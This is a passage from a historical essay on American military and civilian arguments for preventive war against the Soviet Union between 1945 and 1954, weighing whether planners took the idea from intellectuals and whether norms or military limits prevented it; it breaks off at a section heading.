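The punishment Baruch proposed depended on a treaty. Several military papers reached a similar result without one by redefining aggression. Most of the following account of these papers comes from *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, an article by the Army officer and historian Gentile (2000).

The first example appeared in an official history, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's volume on the air campaigns of the Pacific war. The Survey was a large government inquiry into the effects of bombing in the Second World War. The volume, which the Government Printing Office published in 1947, was mainly the work of General Orvil Anderson. After praising the bombing of Japan, it argued that a future enemy that built a force intended for America's eventual destruction would already have committed an overt act of war. It called destroying such a force before the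 enemy could use it "defensive action and not aggression".

Under this argument, a country need not wait until an attack is imminent. The case for striking first depends on the other side's intentions, since most armed forces could be used against someone. In 1947, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its planners were writing war plans that called for a prompt air offensive against Soviet industry. By Anderson's definition, a Soviet general who believed that America meant to use its atomic bombs would have been entitled to attack first.

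### The Crossroads report

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on warships. The Joint Chiefs appointed a board to evaluate the results of the tests, which were called Operation Crossroads. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, and its members and advisers included the Army generals Joseph Stilwell and Albert Wedemeyer and the admirals Ralph Ofstie and William Parsons.

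Beyond assessing damage to ships, the board concluded that atomic bombs, combined with other weapons of mass destruction, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". Because an enemy with such weapons might attack by surprise, the board wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It wrote that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and that the United States had to be prepared to use them before a potential enemy could do it significant damage.

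Gentile writes that when the Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House, they bracketed the paragraphs on this subject so that the president could consider them carefully. In a covering letter, they acknowledged that a substantial turn towards preventive war would be a political decision for the commander in chief, but they did not argue against such a turn.

Secretary of Defense James Forrestal added his own letter, explaining that the bracketed passages concerned new legislation. The law would have redefined aggression and "incipient attack", and made it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States. The word "retaliation" was odd, since the enemy would not yet have done anything to retaliate for. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose it to avoid fully endorsing preventive war. Congress, which has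 the constitutional power to declare war, would have consented in advance to a war that the president might have to start within hours.

The term "incipient attack" leaves unclear whether the board was recommending preemption or preventive war. It could cover an American strike while Soviet crews were loading atomic bombs onto aircraft, which would be preemptive, or one while Soviet engineers were starting up a plutonium plant, which would be preventive. The board's wording leans towards prevention, because a "potential enemy" may not have decided on war. Forrestal's letter is easier to read as preemption, since he wrote about hindering an atomic attack. Gentile treats both as part of a proposed shift towards preventive war, which is reasonable for the board but less certain for Forrestal.

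Gentile incorrectly dates the final report to 29 December 1947. A memorandum by Parsons (1947) shows that the president's naval aide already had a copy on 30 July. The December document is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947). The Chiefs were deciding how much of the report to publish, and they asked the secretary of defense to draw Truman's attention to recommendations by the board's chairman that they agreed with.

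The brackets marked a major question of policy, as Gentile argues, but they may also have marked passages that the public should not see without the president's approval. In a paper that the organisation ICAAD has put online, Atomic Energy Commission staff expected publication to have a "heavy impact" and urged deletions for security reasons.

The Crossroads report is still the strongest evidence that officials studied preventive war. A board appointed by the Joint Chiefs recommended redefining aggression, the Chiefs agreed that the president should consider it, and the secretary of defense described the legislation it would require. Truman did not make it policy. He wrote in his memoirs that many military men had favoured preventive war, and that it was foolish to think war could stop war: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was interpreting the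 period in light of a later theory of deterrence, so the memoirs may make the policy of 1947 sound more settled than it was.

### War plans and early warnings

Gentile's broader argument is that American planners in these years were preparing to win a war, not to deter one, and that preventive war fitted comfortably with their ideas about air power. If bombers would always get through, the best defence was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. The successive war plans all began with an air offensive:

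- **Pincher**, which went through four drafts between April and June 1946, called for a prompt atomic attack on Soviet transport, oil, tank and ball-bearing industries. The Joint Chiefs never formally approved its concepts.
- **Broiler**, which they approved in November 1947, kept the early atomic campaign but assumed smaller forces. Its planners regarded civilian suffering as a bonus.
- **Crankshaft**, from 1948, considered making massive attacks on the Soviet people the main aim, in order to break their will. Its planners drew back because they did not understand well enough whether killing civilians would have that effect.

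These plans show that the United States intended to strike early and hard once a war had begun. An air force could start a war with much the same plan, but Gentile quotes none in which the United States does so. In their own studies, the planners expected the Soviet Union to avoid a major conflict for several years, and thought that if war came, it would be because Soviet leaders had misjudged the risks. Planners who believed this had less reason than Russell to think war was certain.

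A February 1947 memorandum by the Joint Chiefs on industrial mobilisation comes closer to a proposal. The Chiefs feared a surprise attack that would leave no time to expand the arms industry. They wanted the United States to recognise early when "a war is practically at hand" and argued that entering it early would bring important military advantages and might be essential to stop the Soviet Union from dominating the world. This is nearer to preemption, since the war would already be approaching, although the United States could easily be wrong in judging that a war was "practically at hand".

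General Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans and operations, had given a similar warning at the National War College a month earlier. He said the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could use them to inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. Gentile counts him among the people whose views fitted preventive war. In Gentile's account of the speech, Wedemeyer described the danger and the limited time before it arrived, but did not propose an attack.

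### Ofstie's memorandum

Admiral Ofstie, who had worked on the Strategic Bombing Survey and the Crossroads board, was much more direct in a classified memorandum he sent on 8 April 1948 to the chairman of the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Navy. Gentile reports that Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons and had no objection to "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow". Ofstie also hinted that the United States should be willing to launch a surprise attack with bacteria if it had evidence that the Soviet Union intended to use biological weapons.

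The memorandum contains both ideas. The biological attack would have required evidence of a Soviet plan, which makes it close to preemption, while the nuclear war would have had no such condition.

It is hard to know how settled Ofstie's opinion was. In October 1949, when the Navy was fighting the Air Force over money for bombers, he told a congressional committee that strategic bombing was militarily unsound and morally wrong. He may have changed his mind, or written one thing in private and argued another when his service's budget was at stake. A memorandum from one admiral is weak evidence of what the Navy thought, and this one led to no known change in policy.

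### The Air University

The idea of preventive war lasted longest at the Air University, the Air Force's centre for educating officers, at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. Officers could argue publicly in its journal, the *Air University Quarterly Review*.

In the fall 1947 issue, Dale O. Smith proposed sending bombers on one-way missions to the Soviet Union. He argued that the United States could not count on stopping an atomic attack and that "the best defense is the first offense in force." A year later, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in an editorial that the public should be "enlightened" about security in the atomic age so that it would give the country's leaders the power to act against an enemy that was preparing to attack. This was again closer to preemption than to preventive war, but Deichelmann had recognized that voters would have to accept the idea before a president could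 act on it.

Anderson became commandant of the Air War College, the university's senior school, in 1947 and taught the argument of his Bombing Survey volume there. His lectures started from the claim that most attacking bombers would reach American targets. If defence in the air could not stop them, he reasoned, the only real defence was to destroy the industry and bases that supported the enemy's air force. He concluded that what looked like an attack would therefore be defensive. This reasoning gives a country that cannot shoot down bombers a reason to destroy them on the ground, but it does not establish that the enemy was ever going to send them.

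Some officers avoided the problem by assuming that the Soviet Union was planning a preventive war, an idea Gentile calls "reverse-preventive war". This assumption gave airmen a reason to keep a large force ready, either to respond to the Soviet attack or to strike first. The officers were also treating an argument about what America might gain by striking first as evidence of what the Soviet Union would do.

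Cillessen (1997), in *Embracing the Bomb*, argues from their papers that Air Force generals believed America would never fight an unjust war. They expected an aggressor, not the United States, to bear responsibility for the use of atomic bombs, and they expected elected civilians to give the orders. This seems to conflict with Gentile's picture of officers who wanted to strike first, but an officer who accepted Anderson's definition of aggression could hold both views. If the Soviet Union committed aggression by building a bomber force, the United States could attack first and still not be the aggressor.

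### Kenney's letter

In late April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet atomic test, senior Air Force commanders met at Ramey Air Force Base in Puerto Rico. Burr (2007), who edited the conference papers for the National Security Archive, shows that much of the discussion was about preemption. General John Montgomery of the Strategic Air Command said that hitting the enemy's atomic forces before they could strike would require knowing their locations before the war started, but the commanders did not have that information.

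Kenney, who by then commanded the Air University and was Anderson's superior, wanted to go further. On 29 April he wrote a top-secret letter to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. He objected to the phrase "preventive war" because, he said, a "state of war" with the Soviet Union already existed. He argued that the only way to be certain of winning was to take the offensive as soon as possible and hit Russia hard enough to keep it from taking over Europe. Burnham had made a similar claim in 1947, which also presented starting a war as the next move in an existing one.

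Burr thinks the letter may have had little influence. Vandenberg had removed Kenney from the Strategic Air Command because of his poor record there, so Vandenberg was unlikely to take Kenney's advice on how to use the command. But Kenney kept his job, and his opinion stayed mostly private.

### August and September 1950

Four months later, with the Korean War going badly for the United States, two other officials made the argument in public.

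Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said at the Boston Navy Yard on 25 August that the country should prepare to ward off any attack, but also that it should reverse "the traditional attitude of a democracy" and declare world peace to be its objective. It should be willing to do whatever this required, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He added that Americans would become the first "aggressors for peace". Time's *Background For War* (1950) combined his phrases into "a war of aggression for peace", which is harsher than the sentence Gentile quotes but close to the meaning of the speech.

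Matthews proposed something close to Russell's policy. His phrase "compel cooperation" implies a demand the Soviet Union could accept, though he did not say what it was. The State Department disowned the speech the next day, saying that it had not approved the text and that the United States did not favour starting a war of any kind.

Anderson then gave an interview to a newspaper in Montgomery, near his base. Time quoted him as saying he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests" within a week if ordered to. He imagined meeting Christ afterwards and said, "I think I could explain to him that I had saved civilization." Unlike Matthews, he named no terms the Soviet Union could accept.

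Vandenberg suspended Anderson on 1 September. That evening Truman said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in aggressive or preventive war. According to Gentile, Anderson was removed because he had openly challenged the official policy of containment and frightened the public. He had already been lecturing along the same lines at the Air War College for about three years. Matthews, a civilian member of the administration, kept his post until the following summer, when he became ambassador to Ireland.

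*Time* pointed out a military problem with Anderson's boast. By "nests" he evidently meant the factories where the Soviet Union made its bombs. Bombers might destroy all five and still miss the bombs already made and hidden, which the magazine guessed numbered more than ten but fewer than sixty. The Soviet Union could use those against the United States while the Red Army occupied Western Europe. But although the president had restricted what officials could say, *Time* also gave the case for war at some length. It explained that American superiority in usable atomic power would never be greater, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could wreck American industry however many more the United States had.

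Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian strategists of the nuclear age, wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the affair had presented his view to the country more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible. Brodie later recalled in *Strategy in the Missile Age* that preventive war had been a "live issue" before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority". NSC 68 had rejected preventive war several months before the speech and the interview.

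### Project Control

Interest in preventive war continued at the Air University after the public scandal. Around May 1953, Air Force headquarters directed the university to work out how the United States could "control Russia" so that Soviet behaviour would accord with American policies. This work became Project Control. The main contemporary account is the U.S. Air Force's *War Gaming Project Control* (1954), a secret memorandum dated 7 July in which General Richard Lindsay, the Air Force's director of plans, asked the CIA for help. The CIA's replies are filed with it.

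The plan combined military, political and other forms of national power, and it had three phases:

1. **Persuasion** consisted of cold-war actions and "peripheral" wars, meaning wars at the edges of the Soviet sphere.
2. **Pressure** included both limited and general war.
3. **Administration** covered operations after the war.

The sequence resembles an ultimatum spread over several years. The United States would first try to change Soviet conduct by taking the initiative in the cold war. If that failed, it could take stronger measures, up to general war. The third phase assumed that the United States would win and have to govern the defeated country. Lindsay did not explain what would move the plan from one phase to the next, or who would start the general war. The plan included a preventive war if the United States was to start it because persuasion had failed, but was a cold war strategy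 with an added war plan if the Soviet Union was to start it.

The argument for an ultimatum had grown weaker since Russell's proposal. In the earlier example, his ultimatum looked better than waiting if the chance of refusal was below four in ten. By 1954 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and had tested an intermediate hydrogen bomb, so war now would do far more harm. If that harm rises from 10 units to 30 and everything else stays the same, an ultimatum is better only if the chance of refusal is below about 13 per cent. The demand had also grown. Russell wanted Moscow to accept one international authority, while Project Control called for Soviet policy in general to suit the United States, which Soviet leaders were surely more likely to refuse.

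CIA staff worked on the project at Maxwell, especially on the history of the German underground in the Second World War. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, gave the project's officers long interviews and valuable documents. His special assistant, Richard Bissell, discussed the project at Maxwell in late May 1954, and Colonel Raymond Sleeper of the Air Force briefed Dulles and Bissell that summer. By July the Air University had completed its original assignment, and the Air Staff was studying the result under a new, blander title, "Control Through Integrated Military and Political Action".

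The Air Force liked the plan enough to order a war game. It planned to play all three phases eventually, but the first four months would test only persuasion. Lindsay asked the CIA to lend a senior officer for 120 days and warned that the game would have little value without the agency's information and judgment.

The CIA agreed to take a limited part. It named one representative, who would visit Maxwell occasionally and join mainly in the aerial reconnaissance part, and other specialists would come for short visits. Bissell wanted them to act generally as observers and consultants. On 29 July he advised Dulles that they should make clear that their presence did not mean the agency supported any conclusion of the war game "or from Project Control itself". Before the end of the year, the National Security Council had written its rejection of preventive war into the country's basic security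 policy.

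## Whether planners took the idea from intellectuals or reached it themselves

In April 1950, General Kenney claimed that a state of war with the Soviet Union already existed. James Burnham had written something very similar three years earlier. Kenney may have read Burnham, or heard the argument from someone who had. He may also have reached it himself, since Americans had been talking about a "cold war" for some time. Most of the resemblances between civilian writing and military papers in these years could likewise have come from either borrowing or independent reasoning.

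### Four tests of diffusion

People who start from the same facts often reach the same conclusion, so a resemblance proves little. Anyone who thinks that planners learned about preventive war from intellectuals should be able to show four things:

1. The idea appears among the intellectuals before it appears among the planners.
2. Records show a channel between them, such as a lecture, a letter or a shared committee.
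3. The planners' papers repeat reasoning or wording that is distinctive of the source.
4. The planners would probably not have reached the idea from their own doctrine and experience.

The political scientist Peter Haas recommends a similar procedure for measuring the influence of experts. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) advises researchers to identify the experts and their beliefs, trace what they did, show their effect on officials at particular moments, and look for other explanations.

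Distinctive wording shared by a writer and a planner is much stronger evidence that an idea spread than a channel between them, such as a dinner they both attended. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the difference. Suppose that diffusion and independent invention start out equally likely. In a circle as small as postwar Washington's, a historian might find some channel between the two people 90 per cent of the time if the idea had spread, and 70 per cent of the time if it had not. Finding one would raise the chance of diffusion only from 50 to 56 per cent. Distinctive wording seldom matches by accident. If a historian would find a match 40 per cent of the time after diffusion and 2 per cent of the time otherwise, finding one would raise the chance from 50 to 95 per cent, and not finding one would lower it to 38 per cent.

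The test about the planners' own doctrine can show that diffusion isn't needed to explain how they reached the idea, but it can't rule diffusion out. Ideas spread most easily to people who nearly hold them already, so an officer could have learned from Russell something he would have worked out a year later anyway.

### Who wrote first

Russell argued in *Cavalcade* in October 1945 that war might be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join a Western confederation. General Groves wrote his memorandum on destroying any rival's atomic programme about ten weeks later, but a popular British magazine was an unlikely source for the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves also wanted the United States to keep a monopoly, shared at most with trusted allies, and unlike Russell's, his argument did not call for a world government.

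General Anderson's thinking seems to be older than either. Gentile quotes the maxim "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit" from an interview with Anderson that Gentile dates to September 1943, almost two years before Hiroshima. The United States was already at war then, so the maxim was about how to fight a war, not whether to start one. But the same idea was at the core of what Anderson taught at the Air War College from 1947.

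Checking dates can weaken the case for intellectual influence, even in a famous example. Trachtenberg (1999) argues in *Making Grand Strategy* that the policy of containment was in place well before George Kennan's 1947 article, which gave the policy its name and which many people credit with creating it. In his account, Secretary of State James Byrnes made the key decisions at the Potsdam Conference in July 1945, when the United States accepted Soviet control of the areas Soviet armies occupied but resolved to keep the Soviets out of the rest of Europe.

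### Where civilians and officers met

Civilians and officers had many opportunities to exchange ideas, but the known exchanges about striking first were mostly among officers. Gentile's examples from the *Air University Quarterly Review* and the lectures he cites are by officers. The civilian strategist Bernard Brodie taught at the National War College in 1946, but in *The Absolute Weapon*, published that year, he wrote that the main purpose of the armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. An officer persuaded by Brodie would have been less inclined to start a war.

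Brodie's letter to General Anderson of 2 September 1950 is the most direct surviving contact between a leading civilian strategist and a military advocate of preventive war. It shows that Brodie took Anderson's view seriously, but not that he was its source, because Anderson had already been teaching it for three years. If either man influenced the other, the dates suggest that Anderson influenced Brodie, though the passage Gentile quotes doesn't show this.

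Official boards offer a better candidate. Karl Compton, the physicist who chaired the Crossroads board, put his name to its call for a new definition of aggression. But the idea may have come from one of the officers around him. Anderson's volume for the Strategic Bombing Survey, published the same year, also treated an enemy's preparations as aggression, and Admiral Ofstie had worked for both bodies. Ofstie's documented link to both, together with the unusual reasoning they shared, suggests that the redefinition passed from one group of officers to another and reached Compton last. Drafts of the Crossroads report might show who proposed the passage.

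Von Neumann's influence on planners is harder to judge. He advised the Air Force, so he had opportunities to argue for preventive war to officers, but it is not known who heard his famous remark, and no known planning paper repeats his reasoning.

NSC 68's main author, Paul Nitze, also had an academic, Louis Halle, on his drafting team, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze. NSC 68 argued that the "absence of order among nations" was becoming intolerable. Trachtenberg compares this with the French writer Raymond Aron's 1948 argument that America and Russia could not coexist because each was building a world order of its own. Russell and Burnham had reasoned in much the same way. So a premise common among intellectuals did appear in a government paper, whether or not Halle brought it. NSC 68 did not adopt the conclusion, however. It rejected preventive war and proposed to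 force the Soviets back by building up overwhelming strength.

### What officers already believed

Airmen could have reached the idea from their own tradition. Between the world wars, the Italian general Giulio Douhet and the American general Billy Mitchell taught that bombers could decide a war by attacking the enemy's homeland. Anderson's case for destroying enemy bombers on the ground followed easily from that. Gentile notes that historians disagree about how much the two men influenced Second World War planning, but by 1945 American officers widely regarded bombing as a distinct and perhaps decisive way to fight. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs approved a report that treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful means of doing what bombers already did.

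Anderson may even have borrowed the word "nest" from Douhet, who wrote in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that destroying an enemy's nests and eggs on the ground was easier than hunting his birds in the air. In 1950 Anderson boasted that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests". This could be a coincidence, since soldiers also speak of machine-gun nests, but nothing linking Anderson to Russell or Burnham is as close to borrowed wording.

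The attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 had taught the same officers to fear surprise. Civilians drew on that memory too. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, found in her 1962 study of the attack that the warning signs had been lost among irrelevant information. A review of *Blind Oracles* in Origins, a history magazine, describes how her husband Albert, also at RAND, tried to turn the lessons of Pearl Harbor into theories of vulnerability and deterrence. If warning is unreliable, a country can protect its bombers so that they survive a surprise attack and strike back. Anderson's answer was to attack the enemy's bombers before they took off. The two groups evidently reasoned from the same event to different conclusions, and neither simply copied the other.

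Doctrine and Pearl Harbor explain why officers wanted to strike first once war was near better than they explain why anyone would start a war that might never come. For that, officers needed to believe that time was running out, and they could conclude this from the military balance without philosophers' arguments. Trachtenberg studied the changing balance in an earlier article, "A 'Wasting Asset'", whose title refers to the American nuclear lead. He explains in a later summary that the United States decided on a large military build-up in late 1950, but the balance took two full years to change. Project Control began around May 1953, soon after the build-up had taken effect and before the Soviet Union had many bombs. Russell's campaign had ended almost four years earlier. Kenney's letter came eight months after the first Soviet test. The timing of military interest fits the changes in weapons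 better than the dates of books and articles.

### RAND and the Air Force

RAND had the closest formal tie to the planners. It began as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company and became independent in May 1948, but Johnson's *A Litany of Horrors* points out that it still received most of its money from the Air Force. By then Groves, Anderson, the Crossroads board and Ofstie had already written their papers. Albert Wohlstetter joined RAND only in 1951. RAND therefore came too late to be the main source of the idea of striking first, though it could have strengthened the idea.

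The contract guaranteed RAND a hearing but not agreement. *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (Szalai 2014), a doctoral thesis based partly on archives, compares several of RAND's attempts to persuade the Air Force. An ambitious study of strategic bombing failed, while a later study of how vulnerable American bomber bases were to surprise attack had a lasting effect on thinking about deterrence. Szalai argues that people accept an idea when it fits their traditions, interests and existing beliefs, and that experts can improve the fit by how they present it. If that is right, it should have been easy to persuade airmen who believed that the bomber would always get through to favor preventive war. It should also be unusually hard to prove that anyone did persuade them, since they might have reached the idea themselves.

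One RAND argument about striking first is known to have reached planners, but it was about a Soviet attack. On 23 October 1952 the analyst E. W. Paxson wrote a memorandum, "When Should Stalin Push the Button?", which concluded that June 1953 would be the best time for the Soviet Union to start a world war. He estimated that it would then have about 150 atomic bombs. If half were wasted, the rest would still come close to the 100 hits he thought would halve American munitions production for two years. He also expected new missiles to help protect Soviet cities, and the Western alliance to be too strong after 1953 for a quick conquest of Europe. June's short nights would also give American bombers less darkness to hide in.

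Paxson had applied the closing-window argument to the Soviet Union. Air Defense Command's *USSR Attack Planning Plan* adopted his date and assumed that the attack would come on 1 June 1953. It listed steps that Soviet forces would probably take in the preceding 120 days, such as recalling recently demobilised soldiers and moving bombers to forward bases. Another Air Force study group accepted Paxson's method but doubted his numbers, guessing that Soviet leaders would want 500 to 1,000 bombs before they took such a risk. Stalin died in March 1953, and the Soviet Union did not attack that June.

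Paxson's letter certainly reached the planners, and they certainly borrowed a specific date from it. Yet they wrote that their own discussions had "prompted" their choice of period and that the letter "supported" it, so they seem to have been thinking along these lines before they used him as an authority. Paxson wanted to study whether the West could contain a Soviet attack with the weapons it had. He did not argue for an American first strike, though his argument could easily lead to one, because an officer who expected war in June would have had a reason to attack in May.

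### Airmen and the public

Ideas also travelled from the armed forces to civilians. In *A People's Air Force*, Call (1997) describes a long campaign to win public support for air power, which Mitchell had begun between the wars. After 1945 its advocates used speeches, radio, magazine articles, novels and films to argue that bombers had revolutionised war, and the Air Force worked with Hollywood. Through much of the 1950s, advocates presented the Strategic Air Command as the nation's salvation. Marshall Andrews, a critic of air power, complained in 1950 that newspapers and popular magazines would not accept articles attacking its claims.

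The campaign spread the belief that bombers could win quickly, which lowered C1, the expected cost of war now, though it did not advocate preventive war. Civilians who argued for an ultimatum depended on this belief but could not check it. Russell attributed his confidence in a quick victory to unnamed "people who knew", so on this point he was evidently repeating what insiders had told him. The campaign faded in the late 1950s as fear of nuclear war grew and hostile novels and films became more common.

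### When experts do change policy

Haas calls a network of recognised specialists an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Such groups gain influence when officials face a technical problem they do not understand, especially after a crisis or a failed policy. Their influence lasts when members take government posts.

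The civilian advocates of preventive war fit this description badly. Russell and Burnham disagreed about who should rule after the war, shared no methods, and had no standing as military experts. The airmen fit it much better because they shared a theory of how bombing wins wars, a professional school and a journal, and they already held government posts. They were also confident, so they had little of the uncertainty that, in Haas's theory, makes officials seek outside advice.

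The historian Bruce Kuklick is more sceptical about experts in general. His *Blind Oracles* (2006) follows RAND analysts, foreign policy scholars and intellectuals in office from 1945 until after the Vietnam War. According to the review in Origins, he finds that the Air Force of the 1950s generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they justified a larger budget, and that many of the experts' theories served only as justifications or scapegoats. Air Defense Command's use of Paxson looks like a small example of this. But Kuklick also finds that experts had much more access under Kennedy, and he blames some of them for applying abstract models to Vietnam. That criticism implies that some officials took the models seriously and did not use them only as excuses.

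Arms control is the strongest counterexample to the view that experts merely justify policies already chosen. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a group of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory and that the Kennedy administration and its successors turned it into policy. Most of the theory dates from 1958 to 1960. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to it, and an enlarged edition sold all 20,000 copies printed. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the group, became Kennedy's science adviser. He later recalled that working on a government defence study in 1957 had convinced him that no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war. This research seems to have changed the policy he wanted.

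The theory also held that defending one's own cities against missiles could make war more likely, an idea that officers were unlikely to invent. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 100. Against a full attack, the interceptors stop only a tenth of the warheads. But if one country strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads, its interceptors can stop all 100 that remain. The defence therefore helps the attacker far more than the victim. Adler quotes Trachtenberg's judgment that most senior officers found such theories "odd".

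Adler traces the idea of arms control as far as the Soviet Union. RAND analysts saw no interest in it among Soviet military planners in the early 1960s. In early 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race to scientists from both blocs at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. That November the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile defence system, so the paper had not yet persuaded the Soviet government. A joint study group of Soviet and American experts began meeting in 1965, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, including the American lead in technology and the hope of saving money. American leaders also wanted arms control to help manage the dispute over Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons. The experts were not the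 only cause, but unlike the case for preventive war, the arms-control case passes all four tests in the United States.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article as evidence that experts can strongly influence powerful institutions. The author describes the arms controllers as similar in many ways to effective altruists and mentions having used Adler's work to draw lessons for governing military AI.

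### From the 1990s to the Iraq war

On 1 June 2002 President George W. Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". The National Security Strategy followed in September. Its main departure from Cold War thinking, Record (2003) explains, was the claim that deterrence and containment might not work against rogue states seeking weapons of mass destruction. Preventive war had become policy, and the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. This time, some of the people who had argued for preventive war held office.

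The historian Andrew Bacevich, writing in New Left Review, traces the doctrine to Albert Wohlstetter, who left RAND for the University of Chicago in 1964. Bacevich finds one theme throughout Wohlstetter's work, that the present situation is bad and will get worse without drastic action. He argues that Wohlstetter's followers had wanted for decades to eliminate threats before they grew, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them their chance.

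According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Wohlstetter chaired Paul Wolfowitz's dissertation committee. Wolfowitz was deputy secretary of defense in 2002. Wohlstetter also informally mentored Richard Perle, who chaired a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and taught Zalmay Khalilzad, who later became ambassador to Iraq.

It is less clear that Wohlstetter's students learned the idea of preventive war from him. In 1963 he dismissed both the slogan "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" and the demand for immediate disarmament as counsels of desperation. The belief that defence is never enough is also too common to trace to one source. Anderson held it in 1943, before Wohlstetter joined RAND. Bacevich therefore gives a plausible account of how the idea could have passed from Wohlstetter to his students, but only weak evidence that it did.

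The evidence is better for the specific decision to attack Iraq. Wohlstetter and Fred Hoffman published a case for going back into Iraq in 1991, soon after the Gulf War. In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a policy group in Washington, sent President Clinton an open letter urging him to remove Saddam Hussein from power, by force if necessary. Wolfowitz, Perle, Khalilzad and Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's secretary of defense, all signed it. The same people proposed the same target in both periods, so the connection can be traced without looking for borrowed phrases.

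They had not persuaded Clinton to invade, however, and the September attacks changed what a president could do. Haas's theory predicts this, since a crisis makes officials look for new ideas. The historian Melvyn Leffler argues instead in *Think Again* that Bush's policy was a return to an American tradition of acting alone that goes back to the founders. Several officials who made the case for war, including Vice President Dick Cheney, were not Wohlstetter's students, and Cheney had been secretary of defense during the Gulf War. But the campaign of the 1990s helps explain why the United States chose Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. Neither the attacks nor a tradition of acting alone explains that choice.

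Scholarship also came after the policy. In July 2008, more than five years after the invasion, a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment defended a general need for preemption or preventive war. The study was too late to influence the decision to invade, and it fits Kuklick's picture of experts who justify what officials have already done.

### Which links the records support

The evidence best supports the view that planners and intellectuals reached the idea of preventive war separately between 1945 and 1954, by reasoning from the same facts, with some borrowing among officers. Russell, Burnham or von Neumann may have taught the idea to American planners, but this is unproven. The table lists the main links and the records most likely to confirm or rule them out.

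| Possible link | What the evidence supports | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Prewar air doctrine to Anderson | Very likely, from the shared reasoning | Anderson's lectures and papers at Maxwell Air Force Base |
| Anderson's Bombing Survey volume to the Crossroads board | Plausible, with Ofstie as the connection | Drafts of the Crossroads report and Ofstie's papers |
| Burnham to Kenney | A resemblance only | Kenney's letters and the Air University's reading lists |
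| Von Neumann to Air Force planners | Plausible, but with no named listener | His papers at the Library of Congress and RAND's files |
| Brodie to Anderson | Contact shown, influence unlikely | The rest of their correspondence at Maxwell and in Brodie's papers |
| RAND to Air Defense Command | Shown, for a Soviet attack | Records of the command's earlier discussions |
| Military insiders to Russell | Plausible, from his own remark | Russell's letters of 1947 and 1948 |
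| Wohlstetter's circle to the Iraq war | Strong for the choice of target, weaker for the general doctrine | Drafts of the 2002 strategy and Wohlstetter's papers at the Hoover Institution |

The Project Control papers at Maxwell may be the most useful of these collections. They include a paper, cited by Trachtenberg, that Nitze wrote in September 1954, after he had left the government. In it he favoured accepting a greater risk of general war to get a satisfactory settlement with the Soviet Union. The project's officers therefore had access to the thinking of at least one important civilian, but the Air University had already finished its original assignment by September. Earlier drafts and letters could show whether Nitze helped shape the plan or whether the officers collected his paper because it matched their views.

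## Whether norms or military limits prevented a preventive war

American planners studied preventive war for most of a decade, but no president ordered one. One explanation is that Americans, including their leaders, thought starting such a war was wrong. Another is that the United States could not have won without losses it was unwilling to accept. Which explanation is right matters for later cases, because a norm could restrain even a country that was certain to win, whereas a military limit disappears when weapons improve.

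### The belief that America does not strike first

In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that a norm against preventive war decisively restrained the United States as Soviet and then Chinese power grew. He writes that for several decades after 1945, politicians and the public regarded starting a war without an attack or an imminent threat as plain aggression and contrary to the American character. Gentile adds that even leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it, because the idea of attacking first offended this ideal.

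Presidents spoke as if there were a norm against preventive war. Truman rejected such a war in his broadcast of September 1950 and again in his memoirs. At a press conference in August 1954, Eisenhower said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. But he began with the ruined cities and the dead that any such war would now involve. He added only later that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against the idea. His answer therefore supports both explanations, the norm and the military limits.

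The 2008 Office of Net Assessment study lists several reasons why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly and concludes that the most important was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. This is useful evidence because the study's author wanted to defend preemption and preventive war, and so had little reason to exaggerate the aversion.

The same study shows that the belief rested on an inaccurate view of American history. Presidents Polk, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt took actions that the author considers preemptive, as did Franklin Roosevelt in 1941. The author also thinks the world disapproved of preventive war less when it founded the United Nations in 1945 than when it founded the League of Nations in 1919, because the failure to stop Hitler had made people more tolerant of early action. Russell drew that lesson from appeasement. The norm was therefore under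 some strain when the nuclear monopoly began, although Pearl Harbor had given Americans a recent reason to hate surprise attacks.

### The nuclear taboo

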